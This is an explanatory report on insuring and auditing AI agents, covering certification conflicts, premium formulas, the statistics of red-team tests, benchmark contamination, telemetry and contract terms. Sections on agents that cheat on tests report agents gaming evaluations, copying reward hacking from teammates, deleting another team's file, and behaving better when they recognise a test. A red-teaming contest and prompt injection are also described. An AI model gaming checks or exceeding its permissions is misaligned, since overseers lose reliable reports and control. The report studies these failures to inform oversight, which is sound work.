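AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. More organisations share such work under ISO 42001 and the older SOC 2, an attestation of a company's general controls. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Outside firms do part of the work. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI offers an audit of a company's policies, processes and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the company seeking certification chooses its auditor, and an auditor known to be strict may lose customers. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

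According to a consultancy's listing on AWS, auditors aren't allowed to also prepare a company for certification. But the Cloud Security Alliance says that AIUC's own staff help a company fix gaps in its safeguards and then test the result. That may make agents safer, since the people who know the tests best advise on the fixes. However, a poor score would reflect badly on AIUC's advice, and the fixes may suit AIUC's tests better than they address the failures customers encounter.

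Selling certificates could encourage AIUC to be lenient. Companies pay for certification to get a badge they can show customers, and AIUC gains more from passing a client than from disappointing one who then tells others not to apply. Its business also depends on wide adoption of the standard, according to TBPN Digest, and hard tests slow adoption. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

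AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be accurate. AIUC loses money on a lenient test if it has to pay for the mistakes of a dangerous agent it certified. Rating agencies had no such liability for the bonds they rated. The Zeno.FM episode makes the same point, that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game".

Buyers also create some pressure for strong tests. About 100 security leaders from large companies meet every six weeks to help shape the standard. Many of them will decide whether to let other firms' agents into their own systems, so weak tests would hurt them. But companies such as ElevenLabs also contribute to the rules that apply to their own products, and they have more to gain from tests they can pass.

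### Who pays the claims

The founders' reply is convincing only to the extent that AIUC shares the losses. In February 2026, TBPN Digest reported that traditional insurers "currently hold the risk on their balance sheets", so they pay the claims, at least initially. AIUC designs the policies with these insurers and relies on their capital.

AIUC could still share in the losses from claims. An insurer can tie part of a partner's commission to how profitable the policies are, or require the partner to pay a fraction of each claim. AIUC has not published terms of either kind. Kvist's expectation of early losses doesn't show that AIUC shares in the losses from claims, since a young company can lose money on salaries and testing alone.

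Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 a year in fees and commission by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, whose expected claims are $300,000 a year. Looking only at this one agent, AIUC profits from passing it when

fees and commission > AIUC's share of claims × expected claims.

AIUC gains the whole $60,000 if it bears none of the claims, and $30,000 if it bears a tenth of them. Passing the agent stops being profitable only when AIUC's share reaches a fifth.

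Concern for its reputation could make AIUC strict even with no share at all, because insurers would stop backing its certificates if the agents it certified produced too many claims. That threat works slowly when serious claims are rare. If AIUC passed ten doubtful agents, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of a large loss, there would be an 82% chance of no large loss in the first year. AIUC would collect its fees immediately, and the insurers would have little evidence that the tests had been too easy.

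## Red-team results and monitoring data as a basis for price

It isn't known how much the test results behind an AIUC-1 certificate change anyone's premium. Trout and colleagues have proposed a formula in which tests and usage data would determine much of the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss is the product of the first three terms. Insurers usually estimate them from past claims, but AI agents have produced few claims so far. Trout and colleagues also think agents change too quickly for old claims to predict new ones, so they would test the agent the customer is running now.

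### A premium for the furniture shop

Probability is the chance that something goes wrong in a single use of the agent. Trout and colleagues would estimate it with a performance evaluation, a test of how often an AI system fails under the conditions in which it will be used. For the furniture shop, testers might ask the agent ordinary questions about deliveries and returns and count the wrong answers. An industry average would not reflect differences between shops that give the same model different instructions and safeguards.

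Severity is what a claim costs. Insurers can estimate it partly from past incidents, including those without AI, because a mistaken promise of a refund costs about the same whether a clerk or an AI agent made it. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues would use red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or break its rules to find weaknesses. Red teaming can reveal large losses but can't rule out larger ones, so they overstate its value when they describe it as bounding the upper end of severity. If a red team tricks the agent into paying a $3,000 refund, for example, a $30,000 loss may still be possible. A payment system that refuses any refund above $200 sets a firmer limit.

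Insurers normally measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly, for example by counting the agent's requests to its underlying model. The inputs below are all invented.

| Term | Value for the shop | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $500 per claim | Past incidents |
| Probability | 0.01% per conversation | 1% wrong answers in a test, of which 1 in 100 leads to a claim |
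| Exposure | 240,000 conversations a year | Usage data |
| System factor | 0.90 | Better safeguards than average |
| Sector factor | 0.80 | Furniture is less risky than finance |
| Accumulation factor | 1.25 | Many customers depend on the same model |
| Profit margin | 25% | The insurer's choice, which here also has to cover its running costs |

The expected loss is $12,000. The three factors reduce it to $10,800, and dividing by 0.75 gives a premium of $14,400.

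The premium is proportional to the failure rate, so a shop that halved its wrong answers would pay $7,200, a 50% discount. Cyber insurers usually offer at most 25% for good security. But the premium is also proportional to the share of wrong answers that lead to claims, which the test doesn't measure. If that share were 1 in 50, the correct premium would be $28,800, even with the same test results.

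The system factor rewards safeguards that probably reduce risk, even if nobody can say by how much. One example is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Some defences look for suspicious wording, which an inventive attacker can avoid. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, keep the agent's instructions separate from the data it reads. Trout and colleagues think insurers should charge less to cover systems with this second kind of defence. As a precedent, they cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

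The system factor can reward the same safeguard twice. If the testers left the shop's answer-checking software on, the 1% failure rate already reflects it, and a further 10% off rewards it again. Pennsylvania's discount for safety committees may have the same flaw. It makes more sense to use the system factor for defences against attackers, which a test with ordinary questions doesn't measure.

The accumulation factor accounts for failures that hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. In the shop's premium, the factor of 1.25 adds $2,160 to the expected loss, enough to cover a 2% yearly chance of a faulty model update that costs the shop $108,000. But an insurer with 1,000 such shops would collect $14.4 million in premiums and owe an extra $108 million in the year of the faulty update. Selling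 more policies wouldn't spread this risk, because the update would hit every shop in the same year.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, including invented answers. For the furniture shop, this could remove from coverage much of the risk that the performance evaluation measured. They also accept that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether an invented answer came from the model or from the shop's settings.

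### What a test score can establish

If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If an agent passes all 300, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* tests with no failures is 3 ÷ *n*.

A 1% failure rate still allows 2,400 failures a year at the furniture shop. For a failure as serious as deleting the order database, an insurer might want to rule out rates above one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests covered 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even passing every test in one category would only show that the failure rate there is below about 0.7%.

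When the agent does fail some tests, the estimate can be very imprecise. If it invents answers to four of 400 questions, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27% to 2.54%. The shop's premium could then range from $3,900 to $36,600.

To charge two customers different prices, an insurer has to be able to tell their agents apart. Suppose one agent fails 1% of the time and another 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts per agent is

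*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

One advantage of insuring software is that it is quick to test. A cyber insurer would need to follow thousands of firms for a year to learn whether a discount reduces attacks, but a tester can automate 2,300 questions and repeat them after every update. The calculation behind that number holds only if the questions are independent and resemble normal use.

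### Why red-team attempts are a poor sample

Testers often produce 300 attempts by writing each of 30 questions in ten different ways. An agent that handles one wording will probably handle the others, so the extra nine add little information. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5), and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 1% to more than 5%.

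Red teamers also learn as they go: those who find a trick that works will use it again, while most people find nothing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, includes the results of a red-teaming contest held the month before. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' rules 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. A different group of participants might have produced a very different rate.

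Red teamers also don't behave like customers. For an earlier contest, Gray Swan (2025) chose 44 harmful behaviours for participants to provoke and paid $171,800 in prizes. Hardly any of the furniture shop's customers will be trying to make its model misbehave, so an insurer can't use the 2.8% as the probability of failure in the formula. It would need to know how many attackers the shop will face and how long each will persist. The most resistant model in the November contest broke in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

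Test results for one agent may also not apply to agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the shop adds a second agent and each can see the other's work, separate test scores could badly underestimate how often they fail, and the failures would come in clusters. For such systems, Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, in which testers corrupt one agent's output and check whether the others contain the error.

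### How a score can improve without lower risk

If the testers use the same 400 questions every quarter, the shop can raise its score by writing the 400 correct answers into the agent's instructions. Its next score will be perfect, but the agent will make the same mistakes as before when customers ask anything else.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a well-made test can become less reliable over time. It consists of 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests of whether a model's solution works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and stopped reporting scores 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions, which shows that the models had seen them in training. OpenAI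 concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure.

OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them. Many had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet by September 2026 the top score had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may pass some by guessing correctly what the checks require, but for many of them it is more likely that the model had seen the answers. Models did become much better at programming over this period, but the score stopped reliably measuring how much better.

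Replacing the test solved the problem only briefly. OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were also broken. Some of the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

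Even a valid pass may not show that a system produces the outcome an insurer cares about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that had passed the benchmark's automatic checks, and they would have rejected many of the solutions. Similarly, a shop's agent could give an answer that a grader marks correct but a customer finds misleading.

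Scores can also rise because the tester changed the testing software. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software through which models attempt the problems in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. An insurer that compared results from before and after the upgrade would credit the agent with an improvement that came partly from the new software.

Testing with questions the company hasn't seen helps, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. But to fix a problem, a company needs to know which questions its agent failed, so each round of testing uses up some of the questions. A retest needs new questions about the same weakness, or it will only show that the company has fixed its agent's failures on the old ones.

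The shop could get a flattering score without seeing the questions by submitting a version that answers only in English, although a third of its customers write in Spanish, or one that can't pay refunds. A score can also go out of date if the shop changes the model or the agent's permissions between AIUC-1's quarterly tests. If it raised the agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the agent would make mistakes just as often, but the largest possible mistake would cost ten times as much.

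A discount for red teaming can also reward the exercise instead of the repairs. If an insurer takes 10% off for four exercises a year, a company can run all four, find 20 weaknesses, fix two and still get the full discount. The insurer would do better to base the discount on the results of a second test. Trout and colleagues propose a version of this, with two rounds of auditing and time for repairs in between. Customers that fix the problems keep their terms, while the others face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

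### Agents that cheat on tests

Sometimes the agent itself produces a misleading score by exploiting a weakness in the test, so that it appears to have solved a difficult task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the capability tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Testers can search records of the agent's actions for cheating, but NIST warns that its own search may have missed cases.

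Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, depending on the model, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A business could suffer the same kind of loss, so an insurer has good reason to ask which model a customer uses.

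The figures are too rough to use directly as a price factor. The test has only 25 scenarios, which testers run repeatedly, so small differences mean little. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting prompt injection. (Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.)

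Some models also show signs of recognising tests, so they may behave better in a test than they do in use.

### What monitoring data can show

A test shows only how an agent behaved on the day it was tested. To learn how it behaves afterwards, an insurer could use telemetry, which is data that a running system automatically sends about its use and behaviour. Trout and colleagues compare telemetry to the devices that car insurers use to monitor driving. They suggest getting it from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing, which already hold much of it. Cyber insurers have similar arrangements with cloud companies, but for AI this is still a proposal.

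| Data from the provider | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the content filter is on | The shop hasn't switched it off | Whether the filter catches harmful answers |
| Model version | The agent still uses the model that testers examined | Whether the returns policy it looks up is current |
| Number of blocked requests | The filter is blocking something | Whether a fall means fewer attacks or better-disguised ones |
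| Refunds and other important actions | How often the agent acts, and whether approval steps run | Whether the person approving a refund read the request |
| Topics of conversations | The agent has moved from customer service into financial advice | Whether the advice is right |

Telemetry is useful for detecting changes after a test. An insurer that learned of a new model or a new use could ask for another test instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. Telemetry is also much harder to fake than an attestation, because the data comes from the provider, not the customer.

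Monitoring data doesn't measure harm. If an AI agent tells 200 customers that they have 90 days to return a sofa when the limit is 30, every safeguard may appear to be working normally, and the insurer finds out only when customers complain.

A provider also sees only the activity that passes through its own systems. The shop could use a second provider for some tasks, or run a free model on its own computers. The insurer could detect some of this by comparing the telemetry with other records, just as a car insurer can compare the mileage in an app with the odometer. If the shop's accounts show 1,000 refunds by the agent and the telemetry shows 700, 300 went through a system that the insurer isn't monitoring.

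### Pricing an agent's actions

The most detailed proposal for using such data comes from Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They call it trace-economic underwriting. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did during a task. Their software sorts each step into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting, and gives it a risk score:

score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (scope of damage, uncertainty, timing, clarity of cause)

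Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, so it always scores 0, while permanent deletion has an irreversibility of 1. The software combines the scores into one figure for the whole task, with extra weight on the riskiest steps, and converts that figure into a probability of failure. Fixed rules then determine the estimated loss based on the customer's type of business, the value at stake and the policy terms.

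In a worked example, an agent corrects some code and then alters a live company database without a trial run. Eight of its ten steps score 0, and the database change accounts for most of the risk. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, for an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is

1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5% of cases + $50 = $12,324.

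Xu and colleagues put the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at about $18,300, which looks too low. If 22% of cases end in a loss and those losses average $29,200, the worst 5% must average at least $29,200, and the premium should be at least $15,600. Either premium is a reason to stop the agent for human review before it touches the database, since Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs this kind of customer about $80.

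In a test on 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer of a product the same price missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, and pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. But the simulation generated each trace from the task's true probability of failure plus a little noise, so the traces already contained most of the information needed to set the price. Real traces are much less informative. On 5,000 real programming tasks, the score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

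Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real traces to test whether the scores could be used to decide when a person should review an agent's work. Reviewing 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but sent 51.3% of tasks for review. The agents' actions were real, but the losses were hypothetical. The researchers used rules to assign each task a dollar value and to set how much of the loss a review would prevent, so the 72% figure depends heavily on their assumptions. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses, and that they had no insurance claims to compare them with.

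In these experiments, accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when somebody intervened before a risky step. This isn't evidence against discounts, because the customers in the model can turn down an expensive policy but can't use their agents more safely in response to the price. A real customer facing a $12,000 premium might start doing trial runs.

A customer might also look for an easier way to lower the score. The software identifies actions partly by recognising familiar commands, so a developer could hide a deletion in a script with a harmless name and perhaps get a lower score. A customer could also move its riskiest tasks to an agent that the insurer doesn't monitor. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, mainly so that their traces are comparable, but this would also make it easier to notice a task given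 to the wrong agent.

Car insurers know that driving scores predict claims because they have compared the two. An AI insurer could do the same by scoring every agent when its policy begins and comparing the scores with claims a year later. If 10% of the worse-scoring half and 5% of the better-scoring half had a claim, about 870 policies would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

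## Discount terms that make paper compliance unprofitable

An insurer can offer a useful discount before it knows exactly how risky an agent is, as long as the customer gains more by repairing the agent than by pretending to. Take a department store whose customer-service agent can pay refunds. The store pays $200,000 a year to insure the agent, and the insurer expects $150,000 in claims. (The store's figures are invented, except where a source is named.)

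The agent sometimes promises or pays refunds that the store's returns policy doesn't allow. To fix this, the store could buy software that checks every refund against the policy, for $15,000 a year, and have staff approve the 1,000 or so refunds above $200. Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs a customer-support business $45, so the approvals would cost $45,000. Both repairs together would cut expected claims by $60,000. They would also cost the store $60,000 but save it only $40,000 in losses that its insurance doesn't cover, so it won't make them without a discount. With 15% off its premium, or $30,000, the store comes out $10,000 ahead.

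Complying only on paper costs about $5,000. The store sends every refund to its staff during testing, then lets the agent resume paying refunds after the testers leave.

### The terms in order

| Term | What the store agrees to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version and permissions | The discount covers one model, one set of instructions, a list of tools and a $200 limit on refunds without approval | Xu and colleagues propose similar terms |
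| Hidden tests | An outside team asks the agent 400 difficult refund questions that the store has never seen | AIUC-1 already requires outside tests; a discount based on hidden questions is a proposal |
| Proof of repair | The store has 30 days to fix the faults, then the team asks 400 new questions | Trout and colleagues propose two rounds with time for repairs |
| Unannounced retests | Each year there is a 60% chance of another test without warning | Cyber insurers already scan customers all year; for AI agents this is a proposal |
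| Notice of changes | The store tells the insurer before it changes the model, instructions, tools or limits | AIUC recommends retesting after such changes; as a condition of a discount, this is a proposal |
| Repayment | After a failed retest, the store repays the $30,000 and pays another $15,000 | Proposal |

Insurers have published few AI policies in full, so some may already include similar terms.

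The permissions matter because, as Xu and colleagues warn, insured customers may start using their agents for riskier work. A version number is not enough to identify an agent. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which is about models that insurers use themselves, notes that a provider can change how much computation a model spends on reasoning without changing the version customers see. The insurer could look for such changes by asking the store's agent the same 50 questions every week. Once the store knows the questions, they can't be used to grade the agent, but a sudden change in the answers would be a good reason to run a new hidden test.

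For the retests, the testers should pose as customers in the ordinary chat window. They can ask mostly about what the agent promises, because testing payments would require real orders.

The agent fails a test if it gets eight or more of the 400 questions wrong. Suppose the repairs cut its error rate on these questions from 3% to 1%. The unrepaired agent would fail about 91% of tests, but the repaired one would still fail 5% by chance. The insurer therefore runs a second test with new questions before it tells the store about the first, and imposes the penalty only if the agent fails both. This catches about 84% of unrepaired agents and wrongly penalises about one repaired agent in 400.

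### Halving the retests

Real repairs cost the store $60,000 and bring it a private benefit of $40,000, while faking them costs $5,000 in paperwork. By the inequality for paper compliance, the repairs are the better choice only if the expected penalty for faking is more than $15,000 higher than the expected penalty for an honest store.

| | 60% chance of a retest | 30% chance of a retest |
|---|---|---|
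| Chance of catching the paper version | 50% | 25% |
| Expected penalty for the paper version | $22,500 | $11,300 |
| Store's gain from real repairs | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Store's gain from the paper version | $2,500 | $13,700 |
| What a store seeking the larger gain does | Repairs the agent | Fakes the repairs |
| Insurer's result, compared with no discount | $9,000 gain | $39,300 loss |

If each test costs $8,000, halving the retests saves the insurer about $2,500 a year per honest customer. But the store then switches to the paper version, and the insurer gives a discount for an agent that is as risky as before. The store switches whenever the chance of a retest falls below about 40%. To prevent this while retesting only 30% of customers, the insurer would need a penalty of just over $60,000.

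Even with a 60% chance of a retest, repayment of the discount alone would fall slightly short, so the contract adds $15,000. The insurer could withhold the discount until the end of the year to avoid collecting the $30,000 from a store that has just failed.

### When the policy is too small

The full programme consists of two opening tests, the possible retest and an occasional second test to confirm a failure. It costs about $21,000 a year per customer. The insurer can pay for this from the $30,000 left after it gives the department store half of the saving in claims.

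The furniture shop's annual premium is $14,400. In the same proportions, the shop would get a discount of $2,160, and the insurer would have $2,160 left for testing, about a quarter of the cost of one test. The programme breaks even at a premium of about $140,000. For it to break even on a policy as small as the shop's, each test could cost no more than about $820, or $2 a question.

The insurer could save money by dropping the opening tests and retesting only 5% of shops each year. But if the shop's costs are also in proportion, deterring paper compliance would take a penalty of about $26,000, nearly twice the annual premium, and few owners would risk that for a $2,160 discount.

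A better option for small shops is probably a limit that the insurer can verify cheaply, such as a block on refunds above $200 in the payment system. Shops on the same platform could also split the cost of testing its shared safeguards, but those tests would miss mistakes in an individual shop's instructions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The contract works only if the testers report what they find, and testers have a reason to be lenient when the store chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat.

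Industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants hired the auditors themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers kept the average fee the same but paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

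Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, but the checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors.

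The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of lower water pollution. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

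The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues later reported that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

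### How far this applies to AI auditors

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its own auditor, much as the plants did. An insurer could instead assign the auditor, pay a flat fee that covers the real cost of the work, and have a second team repeat one test in five. For the department store, the repeats would cost about $4,200 a year, nearly half of the insurer's $9,000 gain.

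An AI agent is easier to re-test than an industrial plant, because a second team can test a saved copy of exactly the same agent, while a plant's emissions may change between visits. The agent's results are harder to grade, because testers may disagree about whether an answer would mislead a customer, whereas two laboratories should roughly agree about sulphur dioxide. Random assignment also requires enough independent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and the market for AI audits is much newer.

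The most important difference is the penalty. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to lose it. An insurer can usually only charge more or refuse cover. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them and someone checks their work. It is weaker evidence that a company would fix its agent after a truthful report if the only consequence were a higher premium.

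Insurers could also borrow the researchers' method for spotting false reports. A repaired agent with a 1% error rate would make six or seven errors, just inside the pass mark, in about 16% of tests. If 70% of an auditor's reports showed six or seven errors, the insurer would have good reason to repeat some of the tests.

### Rewarding reports of incidents

Insurers need to hear about incidents, but a discount for having few of them gives the store a reason not to report them, as it does for employers in workers' compensation. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail without any visible sign, so a low count may also mean that nobody is checking for incidents.

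Suppose two stores each have agents that make 50 serious mistakes a year, but one store reports 40 of them and the other reports five. A discount for fewer than ten reported incidents would go to the store that reported five. Paying for each report made promptly would favour the more open store, but would also reward a store for splitting one mistake into ten reports.

A better discount would reward the share of its mistakes that a store reports. The insurer could examine a random sample of complaints and corrected refunds, identify 30 serious mistakes and check how many the store had reported within five days. The open store would have reported about 24 and the other about three. This discount would not penalize stores that make few mistakes or reward stores that pad their reports. A store could still delete complaints, so the insurer should compare the sample with payment records.

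Prompt reporting makes an agent safer only if somebody uses the reports to fix it. Reports can also become evidence in a lawsuit. According to Trout and colleagues, companies sometimes bury investigation findings for this reason, and insurers have sometimes helped them. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they credit with improving safety. But they doubt that AI developers would volunteer embarrassing near misses, so they also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

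An insurer cannot base a discount on an anonymous database, because it has to know which customer made each report. It could instead promise that a promptly reported near miss will not raise the customer's premium at the next renewal. The insurer would give up some information about risk but hear about more failures.

### Paying for tests or paying for scores

A store can earn a discount for carrying out red-team exercises even if it ignores the results. Basing the discount on the score creates a different problem if the store chooses the testers. A weak team might break the store's agent in two of 400 attempts and a strong team in 20. The store gets a better score by hiring the weak team, but learns less about its agent's faults.

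Trout and colleagues suggest rewarding customers that share summary scores and give testers deeper access to their systems. An insurer could give a small discount for sharing the full results of a store's own red teaming, however bad they are, and keep the larger one for passing tests by a team the insurer assigns. The small discount would encourage the store to look for faults without rewarding it for finding few. It should be less than a serious exercise costs, so that a store would lose money by running one just to collect the discount.

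### Penalties that leave victims unpaid

The store's contract has no clause that voids its cover after a failed retest. Trout lists refusing to pay claims among insurers' usual tools against moral hazard, and Xu and colleagues propose that an insurer could change or void the cover if a customer uses its agent for an undisclosed purpose. Losing cover is a severe threat, but much of the harm can fall on people who broke no rule.

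Suppose the agent exposes customers' bank details, and a court awards them $900,000. The store has $200,000 left. If the insurer voids the policy because the store didn't mention a change of model, $700,000 of the award goes unpaid. If the policy stands and its limit is high enough, the insurer pays the customers in full and collects the $45,000 penalty from the store.

The insurer could still refuse to cover the store's own losses, such as the cost of restoring its records, when an undisclosed change caused them. If the store committed fraud, the insurer could pay the customers first and then try to recover the money from the store. It might not recover much from a store with $200,000, so it has to include that risk in its premiums.

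### A trial of the discount

An insurer could find out whether these terms work by offering them to a random half of its customers. It would give every customer's agent a hidden test before making the offer and an unannounced one a year later. The testers would not know which customers had received the offer. The insurer would also use payment records and complaints to count wrong refunds and other losses the same way in both groups, whether or not anyone made a claim.

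As with the warehouses, any difference in failures and losses between all the stores that received the offer and all those that did not would come from prevention. Any further difference in claims would come from reporting. If the stores that accepted the offer already scored better on the first hidden test than those that declined, that would be evidence of sorting.

If the offer raised the share of agents that pass the later test from 40% to 55%, a trial with about 340 customers would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of stores with a serious loss would take about 6,400. At $8,000 a test, even the smaller trial would cost around $5.4 million, so several insurers would probably have to share the cost or develop cheaper tests.

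The insurers could also vary the terms at random among the customers who receive the offer. If half faced a 60% chance of a retest and the other half 30%, the trial would test the prediction that halving the retests leads stores to fake their repairs. A store that faked them would do well in the announced tests and badly in the unannounced one. For a fair comparison, the insurers would need to give every agent the unannounced test at the end of the year, but apply the penalty only to the stores drawn for a retest.

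## Whether insurers have reason to check

The department store's contract works because the insurer runs the tests and gains $9,000 a year by doing so. Real insurers may not run such tests. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that cyber insurers did little for computer security, and predict that insurers will also do little to make many AI systems safer. Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to make them safer, but only under conditions that don't yet exist.

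### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff first point out that firms didn't have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Early policies mostly covered data breaches, which state laws required firms to disclose. Even after insurers had built up claims records, a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Many AI failures also go unreported, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI wrote the malicious software.

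An insurer without good loss data could still inspect each customer. But cyber insurers mostly used questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their defences, and they set most premiums by revenue or industry. Brokers and clients wanted light checks, and an insurer that demanded more risked losing them to a rival. Insurers also had little evidence about which controls worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack kept some of that evidence out of insurers' files, fearing it would help someone sue.

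If better security barely changes the premium, customers have little reason to pay for it. The insurer may also find it cheaper to limit liability than to reduce harm. If $50,000 of legal work would cut expected payouts by $200,000, and $50,000 of repairs would cut them by $150,000, the insurer saves more by paying for the legal work, even though that work prevents no harm.

The pricing evidence mostly supports Schwarcz and Wolff. More than half of the rate schedules that Romanosky and colleagues collected adjusted for security, but by much less than they adjusted for the customer's size. Schwarcz and Wolff give little weight to the scanning that some cyber insurers now do all year. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be frequent enough for insurers to predict.

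### When insurance could reduce harm

Trout argues that the effect of insurance depends on how careful a company would be without it. If the company already had good reasons to be careful, insurance could only weaken them. Insurance reduces harm when the company's own reasons were too weak and the insurer monitors it closely enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs an AI system with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which is more than the company could pay. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that chance.

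| The company's insurance | What the safeguard saves the company each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000, since it can lose only $50 million | No |
| Full cover, at a price that ignores the safeguard | Nothing | No |
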